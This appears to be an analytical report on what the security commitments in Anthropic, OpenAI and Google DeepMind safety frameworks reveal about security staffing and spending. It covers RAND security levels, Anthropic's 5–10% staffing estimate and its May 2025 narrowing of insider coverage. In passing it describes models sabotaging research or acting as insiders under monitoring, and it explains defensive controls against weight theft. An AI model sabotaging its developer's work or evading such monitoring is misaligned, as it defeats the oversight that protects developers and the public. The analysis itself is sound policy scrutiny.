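# What the security commitments in AI developers' safety frameworks show about security staffing and spending

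## The three frameworks and what their security sections can show about staff and money

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it watches for in its models and which protections it will apply once a model has them. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each publish one. Part of each framework covers security, which means stopping outsiders and dishonest employees from copying or altering the company's most capable models. The frameworks almost never give a budget or headcount for this work, and no outside body certifies that a company meets the security standard it has set itself. Readers have to infer staffing and spending from other commitments, such as which attackers the defences should stop or who must approve access.

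Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 19 September 2023. It was the first such policy from any company, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the whole document in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Earlier editions listed required security controls. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers security partly in a table that sets the company's own plans beside recommendations for the whole industry, and partly in two companion publications, the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports. The most demanding security language in the table is "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. This is one of the industry recommendations, which Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to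 following unilaterally. The Roadmap contains dated goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals, not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the protections already in place, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the security of model weights.

OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework as a beta version on 18 December 2023. The current text is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out capability thresholds in a table. Once a model reaches the level called High in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires security controls that meet a "High standard". A two-page appendix lists what that standard includes. OpenAI had written no security standard for the level above, called Critical, and its rule was to halt further development until it had one.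 In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. The companion has its own section on security risk management.

On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's post of the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, describes a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach that level. Its announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the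 April 2025 framework, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The current version, 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still uses its vocabulary. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers security in two short sections and one column of its tables. For each "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model could contribute to severe harm, Google recommends a security level whose number matches RAND's. These range from "2+" for models that help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation to 4 for models that can do the work of whole AI research teams. Google presents these levels as minimums for the whole field and says its own security may commonly exceed them.

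### Model weights and the RAND scale

A trained model is, for practical purposes, a very large set of numbers called weights. Theft matters mainly because anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, without the developer. While a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can filter its answers, watch for abuse and ban users. It can do none of this with a stolen copy, and it cannot recall the copy.

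A stolen model may also be more dangerous than the version the public can use. Google explains that someone who has the weights may be able to remove the safeguards added in training and use all of the model's underlying abilities. The company's gravest warning is about models that can automate AI research, because an attacker with such a model and enough computing power could quickly build much stronger ones. A separate danger is that an intruder may change the weights rather than steal them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of the company's past goals, considers attackers who would modify a finished model to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve the attackers' own aims.

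How strong the protection should be depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, has become the common yardstick. It sorts attackers into five tiers by the resources behind a single operation, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the tier that a system at each level should usually defeat.

| Security level | Attacker the system should usually stop | Attacker's staff | Attacker's time | Attacker's budget |
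|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 person | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | 1 person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 people | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level cyber institutions in their standard operations | 100 people | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable such institutions in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people | Years | Up to $1 billion |

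The staff and budget figures are rough equivalents. They leave out resources that the stronger attackers already have, such as the tools, infrastructure and legal cover that a state agency at the SL4 tier has built up for other purposes.

Every number in the table describes the attacker's resources. RAND's ten million dollars for SL4 is what an intruder might spend on one operation and still fail, not what a developer would spend on security. From SL1 to SL5 the attacker's budget grows a million-fold and the staff a thousand-fold, but the scale doesn't imply that the defender's costs grow at the same rate. A company that keeps few copies of the weights and lets almost nobody near them could reach a given level fairly cheaply, while one whose researchers work directly with the weights on thousands of machines could spend far more and fall short.

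Security costs are also hard to assign to a single model. Google relies on company-wide security infrastructure, much of which would exist even if it had no AI models to protect. A younger company has to build or buy the equivalent, so it might record higher spending on AI security for the same protection.

RAND lists concrete measures for each level, and an analyst could try to estimate their cost, but a company that names a RAND level has not thereby promised to take those measures. Google says it adopts RAND's goals and principles but not the measures, and quotes RAND's caution that the measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Anthropic's word "roughly" leaves it similar room to use different measures.

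### Four kinds of statement

Resourcing here means the staff, money, computing power and time that a company gives to security. Computing power counts because some protections use a lot of it. Constantin put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring of its models at about 20%. Time counts because strict security slows down everyone else's work, and a security budget would not show that loss. When Anthropic built small prototypes of heavily isolated working environments in 2026, most of the effort went into finding out how much productivity its staff would lose in them.

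The security passages of the three frameworks contain four kinds of statement, and these differ a great deal in what they reveal about resourcing.

An input statement describes what a company puts into security. Anthropic's estimate that security would take 5–10% of its employees is one of very few. An input statement without a number shows a direction at most. In May 2026, for instance, Anthropic postponed one security project because it had moved the relevant resources to another. Readers can infer that the company had to choose between the two projects, but not whether it moved ten people or a hundred.

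A control statement describes a particular protection. For example, Anthropic's web page for its policy (2026) keeps an October 2024 plan to require multi-party authorization for access to model weights, so that no employee can open them alone. Controls cost money to build and run, and the wording occasionally allows a rough estimate of the staff needed. OpenAI requires "24x7 on-call staff" to respond to security incidents. Covering one position for all 168 hours of the week takes just over four people working 40 hours each, and an on-call rota can manage with fewer because staff do most of their waiting at home. The requirement therefore implies a handful of people, and a security department of ten or a thousand could meet it.

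An outcome statement specifies which attackers the protections should stop. Google describes its level 2+ as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Stopping a well-funded criminal group probably takes a serious security team, so proof that a company had done it would be strong evidence about its staff. But a company can state this aim without having any security team.

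A process statement concerns who reviews, decides or reports. In OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a person they name is responsible for "resourcing the implementation" of the framework. Anthropic gives a similar duty to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, who oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources". Both passages are process statements rather than input statements because they identify only who would have to answer for a shortage of resources. Neither company defines what would count as sufficient.

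It also matters whether a framework describes a measure as existing, required or only possible, because a measure that is not yet in place may never cost anything. Anthropic labelled its October 2024 descriptions non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place. Google's list for level 2+ includes dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response, which would be informative about staff, but Google says only that its measures "may include, for example" these items. OpenAI is firmer, saying it "will require" its listed practices for models at the High level. Even so, most entries describe a kind of activity, such as regular review or continuous monitoring, that a company can do more or less thoroughly.

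### How far a statement should move a reader

Suppose the question is whether a company is well resourced, meaning that it gives security enough people and money to deliver the protection it promises. A published statement is good evidence of this only if a poorly resourced company would be unlikely to publish the same thing. The likelihood ratio expresses that idea as a number. It is the probability that a well-resourced company would make the statement, divided by the probability that a poorly resourced company would make it. Multiplying the reader's earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds:

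odds after = odds before × P(statement, if well resourced) ÷ P(statement, if poorly resourced)

This example uses invented numbers. A reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a company is well resourced. The company then promises to protect its models with strong, layered security. If 90% of well-resourced companies and 80% of poorly resourced ones would make this promise, the reader's odds rise from 1 to 1 by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Odds of 1.125 to 1 are a probability of about 53%, so the reader has learned almost nothing about the company's resources.

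Suppose 60% of well-resourced companies would publish an audited figure for the size of their security team, and 10% of poorly resourced ones would. The ratio of these two rates is 6, so if a company publishes the figure, the probability that it is well resourced rises to 86%. Well-resourced companies publish this figure less often than they make the vague promise (60% against 90%), but it is much better evidence because poorly resourced companies so rarely publish it.

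The entries in a long list of controls are not independent pieces of evidence about staff and money. If the sixteen entries in OpenAI's appendix were independent, and each had a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, together they would raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 87%, slightly more than the audited headcount does. But a company that decides to publish a list of good security practice will tend to include all the usual items, whatever the size of its security team, so the second entry adds little to the first and the sixteenth adds almost nothing. The length of a security section is weak evidence for the same reason. The existence of a framework is also weak evidence, because some laws now oblige large developers to publish one.

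The risk of getting caught is mostly what keeps a poorly resourced company from making false statements about its security. That risk is higher for specific statements and for statements that many insiders can check. In its policy, Anthropic commits to showing complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, and it lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. A false description of a control would have to get past all of those readers. This makes the published descriptions somewhat more believable, though GovAI's judgement that the Roadmap and Risk Reports "still largely rely on self-reporting" remains valid. These measures do little to show whether the company has enough security staff and money, because an employee can notice that a promised approval step is missing far more easily than that the security team is a third too small, particularly when the company has never published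 how large the team should be.

Nobody knows the true percentages for any of these statements, because there are too few companies to calculate them from and no list of which ones are well resourced. The ratio is still useful because estimating it requires asking what a company with an understaffed security team would have written in the same place. For most process statements, and for outcome statements that amount to aims, that company would have written nearly the same words.

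### Why companies withhold security detail

Companies have good reason to withhold some of the missing information. An intruder who knows which systems a company monitors, how many people watch the alerts at night and what a request for access to the weights must contain also knows which defenses to target. When Anthropic described its planned controls in 2024, it gave a high-level account, explaining that it was balancing transparency against the need to protect sensitive security details. Anthropic applies the same caution inside the company. Until July 2026, its policy required it to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 reduced the required audience to the group of at least 200, on the grounds that some information is both material to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate more widely.

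The other main reason is commercial. All three companies reserve the right to hold back proprietary information. Anthropic lists trade secrets and confidential business information among its grounds for redaction, along with legal duties, privacy and public safety. OpenAI may redact or summarise what it discloses about its safeguards to protect intellectual property or safety. Google applies "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information" even to what it would tell governments about a dangerous model. Staffing figures fit this category well because they show rivals where a company is putting its effort and help recruiters work out whom to approach.

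Security is a much stronger reason to withhold details than to withhold totals, because an attacker learns a lot from how a company's defenses are arranged and little from what they cost. A company could probably publish its yearly security spending, or the share of its staff who work on security, without helping an attacker. The exception is a very low figure, which would show attackers that the company is an easy target. A company that spends too little could therefore truthfully cite security as its reason for not publishing.

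A company's silence about its security headcount may be only weak evidence that its security is poorly resourced. Economists have a standard argument that silence should count against a company, because firms with good figures will publish them and the public can assume that the rest have something to hide. The argument assumes that firms with good figures lose little by publishing, which may not be true in security. As an invented example, suppose a reader starts out thinking that a company is 50% likely to be well resourced. If 60% of well-resourced companies and 10% of poorly resourced ones would publish an audited headcount, silence lowers that probability to 31%. If fear of helping attackers and rivals leaves only 15% of the well-resourced companies willing to publish, and the rate for the others stays at 10%, silence lowers it only to 49%. The second case looks closer to the actual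 industry, where even the companies that write at length about their security don't give such figures.

A redaction is slightly easier to interpret than an omission, because a budget that was never in the document leaves no trace. Since version 3.4, Anthropic must disclose the existence of each redaction in a public Risk Report and should try to give a brief reason for it, so readers can at least see that the company wrote something and removed it.

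## Anthropic's estimate that security would take 5–10% of employees

For at least sixteen months, Anthropic's policy included an estimate of security staffing, which safety frameworks almost always lack. The estimate was for the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, a set of protections against most attackers who might try to steal model weights, but not against states that target the company specifically. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic expected "meeting this standard of security to require roughly 5-10% of employees", whom it described as "dedicated to security and security-adjacent work".

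The estimate was already in version 2.0, which Anthropic (2024) brought into force on 15 October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), from May, repeated it word for word, even though Anthropic had by then reduced the range of dishonest insiders that the standard had to stop. Protecting against fewer insiders should take somewhat fewer people. The 5–10% range may have been wide enough to cover the difference, but the unchanged wording makes the estimate look more like a rule of thumb than a total added up from a list of posts.

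Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the body of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives no share of employees. In it, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, but says the specifics may change as long as the measures stay equally robust. A staffing level is hardly a protection in that sense, so the promise doesn't commit Anthropic to having 5–10% of employees work on security. Anthropic could halve its security team and still keep the promise if the controls worked as well as before.

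Neither OpenAI nor Google attaches a share of the workforce to the security jobs in its framework, such as on-call staff and insider-risk teams.

### A forecast next to a duty

All three versions that contain the estimate put it in an entry called "Resourcing", part of a list of criteria that Anthropic had to satisfy before it could declare the standard met. The entry opens with the obligation, "Investing sufficient resources in security", which doesn't specify an amount. The estimate comes in the next sentence, where the verb is "expect". Anthropic therefore committed to investing enough in security, and the estimate is its prediction of how much that would be.

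Because the 5–10% figure was a forecast rather than a requirement, Anthropic could have had 3% of its employees in security without breaking the policy, provided that its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer judged that share to be sufficient. A share of 12% would not have shown that the company met the standard, since those employees might have been working on the wrong things.

Anthropic used the same noncommittal verb for its technical controls. For instance, it "expected" its access controls to include encryption and physical security, and its monitoring to include ways of deceiving intruders. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company encrypts its weights, but whether it employs enough security staff is a matter of judgement, and without a number nobody outside the company can challenge that judgement.

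The forecast is much better evidence of how many people the security standard requires than of how many Anthropic had. Anthropic's managers were in a good position to estimate the requirement, and their figure of 5–10% of employees is useful to anyone estimating what a similar standard would take at another AI developer. But an understaffed company could honestly publish the same forecast, because its managers might know that the work needs 10% of employees while only 3% are doing it. The clause doesn't state what share of Anthropic's employees already worked on security.

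Publishing a number would have carried some risk for Anthropic if its security team was understaffed. The company had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). At that size, many employees would have known roughly whether the security team was closer to 20 people or 80, and some would have noticed if the company was making no effort to reach its forecast. The estimate is therefore a little more informative than a promise of strong security, though managers could have answered most complaints by pointing to the vague term "security-adjacent".

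### Converting the share into money

Turning the percentage into a yearly payroll takes two multiplications:

security payroll = employees × share in security × yearly cost per employee

A reasonable first assumption is that each technical employee at an AI company costs $0.5 million to $1 million a year, including salary, stock, benefits and payroll taxes. If 5–10% of employees worked in security, a company with 1,000 employees would have 50 to 100 security staff, costing $25 million to $100 million a year. A company with 5,000 employees would have 250 to 500, costing $125 million to $500 million.

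Anthropic disclosed its headcount in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October 2026 as it prepared to sell shares. EconoTimes, citing the filing, reported about 5,300 employees on 30 September. The table applies the earlier 5–10% estimate to that number and to the 940 employees of late 2024. Its last two columns assume that half of the people counted do work that is only "adjacent" to security.

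| Employees | 5–10% of them | Yearly cost at $0.5m–$1m each | Core security staff if half are "adjacent" | Yearly cost of core staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 940 (Anthropic, end of 2024) | 47–94 | $24m–$94m | 24–47 | $12m–$47m |
| 1,000 | 50–100 | $25m–$100m | 25–50 | $13m–$50m |
| 5,000 | 250–500 | $125m–$500m | 125–250 | $63m–$250m |
| 5,300 (Anthropic, September 2026) | 265–530 | $133m–$530m | 133–265 | $66m–$265m |

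The lower figure in each cost range combines 5% with $0.5 million and the upper one combines 10% with $1 million, so the top of each range is four times the bottom. For the company as of September 2026, uncertainty about what "adjacent" means widens the cost range for core security staff to between $66 million and $530 million, a factor of eight.

The assumed cost per person is also low for Anthropic. Kabir (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that the company's employee costs reached $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is $107,000 per worker per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. At that rate, 265 to 530 people would cost about $340 million to $680 million a year.

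Most of this cost is stock, which *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider, puts at $1.1 billion for the quarter. The remaining $0.6 billion works out to about $450,000 per employee per year, so without stock the same security staff would cost $120 million to $240 million a year. Whether to include stock depends on the purpose, because stock is a cost to the other shareholders but doesn't compete with hardware or outside contracts for the company's cash. Stock also makes developers hard to compare, because two companies with identical security teams could report very different costs if one pays mostly in highly valued shares.

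Both calculations assume that a security employee costs the same as the average employee, and that average includes researchers, salespeople and office staff. Dividing the quarter's bill by the headcount on its last day also slightly understates the cost per person, because the company was growing and had fewer people in July. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about security's share of employees. The totals show what Anthropic's security payroll would be if that share were within the range the company once forecast, and are not estimates of what it actually spends on security.

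The financial burden of having 5–10% of employees work on security also depends heavily on the year. According to 杨, Anthropic's personnel costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023 and 15% of it in the first nine months of 2026. A tenth of the payroll would therefore have equaled over 20% of revenue in 2023, compared with about 1.5% in 2026.

### Whom the percentage counts

Anthropic did not define "security-adjacent" in the clause. In the surrounding text, it expected the standard to involve hardware procurement, cloud infrastructure policy, an inventory of software and the patching of employees' computers, so the term may cover people who do that work. Every large company has people who buy machines and install updates. A company that counted them could come close to 5% without hiring any security specialists, but 5% is a demanding target if they are excluded.

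It is also unclear whether staff who deal with abuse of the models, for example by banning accounts, count towards the security share. The policy covers misuse by customers under separate deployment standards, which suggests that they don't. But they may spend much of the day tracing the same criminal groups that the security team worries about, and many companies would put both teams in one department.

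Counting only "dedicated" employees, by contrast, understates the effort that strict security takes, because it leaves out the time other employees lose to it. If 5,000 other employees each lost 2% of their week to approvals and restricted machines, the company would lose the equivalent of 100 full-time posts. That is more than a security team made up of 10% of Anthropic's staff would have had in late 2024.

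The estimate also excludes people who aren't employees, although the standard relies on some of them. Anthropic expected its audits to include independent testing by renowned "red-teamers", experts who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It also required the standard to hold when its models run in a partner's environment, where the partner's employees do some of the security work. So a company that rents data centres and hires outside testers may have a smaller share of its employees in security than one that does everything itself, and be no less safe.

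The largest cost that the staff estimate leaves out may be computing power. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. If security used just 2% of the compute and infrastructure budget, that would be $179 million, compared with $158 million for 5% of the personnel bill. Converting only the staff share into dollars could therefore easily miss half of the spending. The 2% is an invented figure, but it doesn't seem extravagant for a company that scans its own activity heavily. Constantin's report of a 20% overhead for OpenAI's monitoring also suggests that security could use a lot of computing power, though that overhead is a share of the monitored work, not of the company's whole bill.

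If Anthropic reported the share of its employees who already work on security, that figure would be far better evidence than a forecast, because it would describe people already in those jobs. But readers could compare it with the 5–10% estimate only if they knew that it covered the same kinds of work and when the count was made.

### A share of a workforce that grew more than fivefold

The date of the estimate matters because Anthropic's workforce grew about 5.6 times between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so security's share of employees could have fallen even if the security team grew quickly. If 10% of employees had worked in security at the start of that period, the team would have numbered 94. With no further security hiring, it would have been under 2% of the company by the end. If Anthropic had tripled the team to 282, the share would still have dropped to 5.3%.

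The security team may not need to grow in proportion to the rest of the company. Some of its work stays roughly the same size. Hiring another thousand salespeople, for example, need not increase the number of places where a company stores its weights or the number of people allowed access to them. If a company of 5,000 with 300 security staff made those hires, its security share would fall from 6% to 5%, although the same people would still be guarding the weights. Other security work does grow with the workforce, because each new employee brings a laptop and a set of accounts, and is one more person an attacker could trick or bribe.

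The estimate could now mean two things. It might mean that the standard takes a team of roughly 47 to 94 people, which was 5–10% of Anthropic's employees shortly after version 2.0 took effect. Or it might mean that the standard takes 5–10% of employees whatever the company's size, which is now 265 to 530 people. The wording fits the second reading better, but Anthropic wrote it when it had fewer than a thousand employees, and nothing in the sentence shows that the company had considered a workforce five times as large. The true requirement probably lies between the two ranges, and may well be nearer the higher one.

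### Headcount when AI does some of the work

The share of staff working on security measures effort only as long as people do the work. Anthropic tied its staffing forecast to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which it expected to need at around the time AI could take over some of that work. Under version 2.1, one of the triggers that would make the standard compulsory was having a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". A company with such a model could presumably use it for much of its junior security work too.

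Under its current policy, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI-development activities and "use AI to analyze them" for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Having people read those logs would take many analysts. When models read them, most of the cost moves from payroll to the computing budget, so headcount no longer reflects it. A team of 100 with good tools may therefore do more than a team of 300 did in 2024.

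Yet AI also adds to security work. If engineers use AI to produce several times as much software, security staff have several times as much to check. The models are also potential intruders, and in the same passage Anthropic counts "AI systems themselves" among the insiders its monitoring should cover. A company might run many AI agents with access to its internal systems, but the percentage of employees who work in security doesn't include them, either as security staff or as employees.

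The percentage of employees who work on security can stay the same while the amount of security work for each unit of what a company builds rises or falls. In a hypothetical company of 5,000, 300 people, or 6%, work on security. AI tools triple the output of the other 4,700 but only double the security team's, because a person still has to approve access to the model weights and decide whether an alarm is real. Each unit then gets a third less security work than before. If the security team's output triples and everyone else's only doubles, each unit gets 50% more, with security staff still at 6% of employees.

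Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its staff. EconoTimes reports that revenue per employee was $1.4 million in the twelve months to September 2025 and $6.6 million a year later. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts the later figure just behind Nvidia's $7.2 million. Revenue depends on prices and demand, so these figures don't measure how much work AI does inside the company. They do suggest that the value of the models, and therefore the incentive to steal them, has grown considerably faster than the number of people available to protect them. According to 杨, Anthropic wrote in its filing that the density of talent matters more than the quantity.

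Security headcount is still somewhat informative when it is very low. A company needs people to answer alarms at night, investigate colleagues, and give the second approval when an employee asks for access to the weights. These duties are hard to delegate to a model, partly because the company may be guarding against the model itself. A security team of ten at a company of 5,300 would therefore still be worrying. But the difference between a team of 300 and one of 400 is much harder to interpret than it was when Anthropic first published its range.

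### What version 3.4 keeps

Versions 2.1 and 2.2 gave the Responsible Scaling Officer the same duty as version 3.4, in the same words, to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources". The duty therefore doesn't replace the missing 5–10% estimate, since Anthropic had both for a time.

The duty is weaker without the percentage, because it's hard to see how anyone would demonstrate a breach without a threshold. An employee who thought in 2025 that security was badly understaffed could have pointed to the company's own estimate and asked why the real share was so much lower. The officer might have had a good explanation, but would have needed to give it. An employee with the same worry today can point only to the word "sufficient".

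The duty also extends beyond security to the implementation of the entire policy, including tests of dangerous capabilities and the writing of Risk Reports. An officer could correctly conclude that the policy as a whole has enough resources even if the security team doesn't. The policy also doesn't give the officer a budget or a veto over anybody else's, so the officer may oversee the allocation without controlling it. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, but limits it to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the officer exists and has this duty without assessing whether the resources are adequate.

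Elsewhere in version 3.4, Anthropic comes close to admitting that safety work has to compete for resources. It hopes that publishing dated goals will push forward work that is otherwise "challenging to appropriately prioritize and resource", because such work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. It also says that it will "resource and complete" ambitious research projects on security. These passages are believable, since a company gains little by admitting to internal competition for staff, but they contain no amounts either. The older policy gave a rough idea of the effort required, while the new one lets readers check whether goals are completed but not how much staff time or money they take.

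The removal of the figure is poor evidence that Anthropic reduced its security staff. The company dropped the whole structure of detailed criteria for each safety level and based its new recommendations on written arguments for safety, so it may have removed the staffing estimate only as part of that change. Growth and automation had also made the estimate a doubtful guide. A company would have had these reasons to delete it whether security made up 12% or 3% of its employees. At 3%, it would also have had the reason that its own published estimate made it look bad, so the deletion should count very slightly against Anthropic.

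## How Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard and judged it met

The cost of the ASL-3 Security Standard depends on which attackers it has to stop. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed a large group of insiders from the attackers the standard covers. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying the standard for the first time, to protect a new model, Claude Opus 4.

### The standard in version 2.1

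Under version 2.1 of its policy, in force from 31 March 2025, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack many organisations without singling one out. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten non-state groups that have state-like resources and can build attacks from previously unknown flaws. In a footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an engineer working for a capable foreign intelligence service.

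Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria to declare the standard met. The first, threat modelling, required it to work out who might attack which systems and how, and to plan how to keep that analysis current. A few good analysts could do this. Most of the cost comes from the second criterion, security frameworks, which covers access controls, the safety of software and hardware from purchase to use, monitoring, staffing, and agreement with existing security guidance. The criterion for third-party environments required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the other criteria on a partner's machines.

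The remaining criterion, on audits, required Anthropic only to "develop plans" to audit the security programme and to share the findings with management. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent checks of the threat model and sampling to see whether controls worked in practice. But it did not have to finish an audit before declaring the standard met, or publish any findings. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report accompanying the activation, also describes the criterion as requiring "plans for audits". It adds that outside auditors had already examined the initial design and suggested important improvements. Anthropic did not name the auditors or describe their suggestions.

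### The change of 14 May

In version 2.2, Anthropic rewrote the footnote and divided insiders into two groups. A "basic" insider has no access to systems that process model weights. A "sophisticated" insider has standing access to those systems, or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic kept basic insiders in scope and removed sophisticated insiders, along with any insider working for a state.

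These labels depend on an employee's access, not skill. A skilled hacker in the finance department counts as basic, while a new engineer with a login to the right machines counts as sophisticated. In its version history, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote", but the short edit removed from the standard the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic did not say how many there were.

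On 23 May, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its requirements just before it had to meet them. He placed the activation on the previous day, which dates it to 22 May, eight days after the change. "Quietly" is a little unfair, since Anthropic listed the change in its version history and explained it in the policy's changelog. The company had been less open about dropping a 2023 promise to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the main version history did not explicitly mention that removal.

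### Whether theft by insiders matters

Anthropic made the change because it thought the dangers behind the standard depend little on theft by employees. One danger is that a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its safeguards) seemed more likely than theft to lead to this. Anthropic also judged that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal a model.

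This argument is reasonable about how often theft would happen but less convincing about how much harm a theft would do, because one employee who posted the weights online would give them to everyone with the hardware to run them. Anthropic wrote in the activation report that stolen weights would allow the "persistent and unfettered access" on which its weapons scenarios depend.

The standard also applied to models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic argued that the main danger from these models was sabotage by the AI itself, which can happen without theft. Greenblatt replied that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research, which seems right. Google's most serious warning about theft concerns the same danger. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic discusses models that can automate research on a larger scale than the 2025 standard's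 trigger required. It recommends that any developer with such models guard against malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", up to and including the chief executive. The 2025 standard had to cover every model between those two levels.

The gap probably mattered little for Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that even a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the junior-researcher threshold, though it found that possibility increasingly hard to rule out. Anthropic's reason was therefore adequate for Claude Opus 4, which it was about to release, but much weaker for the models the standard would eventually have to cover.

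Dropping insiders from the standard while keeping criminals is also difficult in practice, because criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against criminals without meeting the old requirement. Stopping a criminal who controls the laptop of an engineer with access takes many of the same controls as stopping the engineer, so the change probably saved little money unless it also weakened protection against criminals. The two threats aren't identical, because a real insider also has the physical security key, knows the systems and can talk a colleague into approving a request.

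### What the timing suggests

Anthropic described activating the ASL-3 standard as a precaution because it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed it. But its policy required the standard unless Anthropic could rule out the need for it, which Anthropic wrote it could not do for this model. If its controls had fallen short, the policy would have required Anthropic to adopt interim measures that gave the same assurance or, failing that, to delete the weights.

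A company had little to gain from excluding employees with access eight days before a launch unless its controls fell short of covering them. The timing is therefore real evidence that Anthropic did not meet the old scope, though it's far from proof. Anthropic may also have made the change because the old footnote was vague about who counted as highly sophisticated, and anyone writing a formal case that the standard was met would have wanted a definition. Greenblatt also allowed that Anthropic might have had measures that met the old requirement for a time but cost too much to keep up. If so, Anthropic did not breach its standard, but controls on people with access were expensive enough to be worth avoiding.

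The new definition was also unclear. Later in 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that a corporate espionage team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, could reach the machines and extract the weights. The standard covered such teams, so he concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach. He gave about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

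Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Another Anthropic employee said instead that the May change had put the scenario out of scope. On this reading, "insiders" can also include people at a cloud provider. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have guessed 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, but later conceded not knowing why Anthropic had worded the definition as it did. Anyone estimating the standard's cost would have faced at least a twentyfold disagreement about how many people it excluded.

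### The controls and what they cost

In the activation report, Anthropic described its main measures as part of "more than 100 new controls". That number is a poor guide to spending, because one control might be a laptop setting and another a year of engineering. Some of the controls were also based on older ideas. For example, Anthropic had already written in July 2023 about two-person approval for access to model weights.

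The most unusual control is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because model weights are very large files:

time needed to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate of outgoing data

In a hypothetical case, a thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. With a limit of one megabyte per second, the same theft would take more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Setting the limit that low without stopping legitimate work is difficult, and to do it Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It called its first version preliminary and expected to reach sufficiently low limits "over time".

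The table groups the controls in the report by the kind of cost they probably involve. The grouping and the pricing judgements are estimates, since Anthropic gave no costs.

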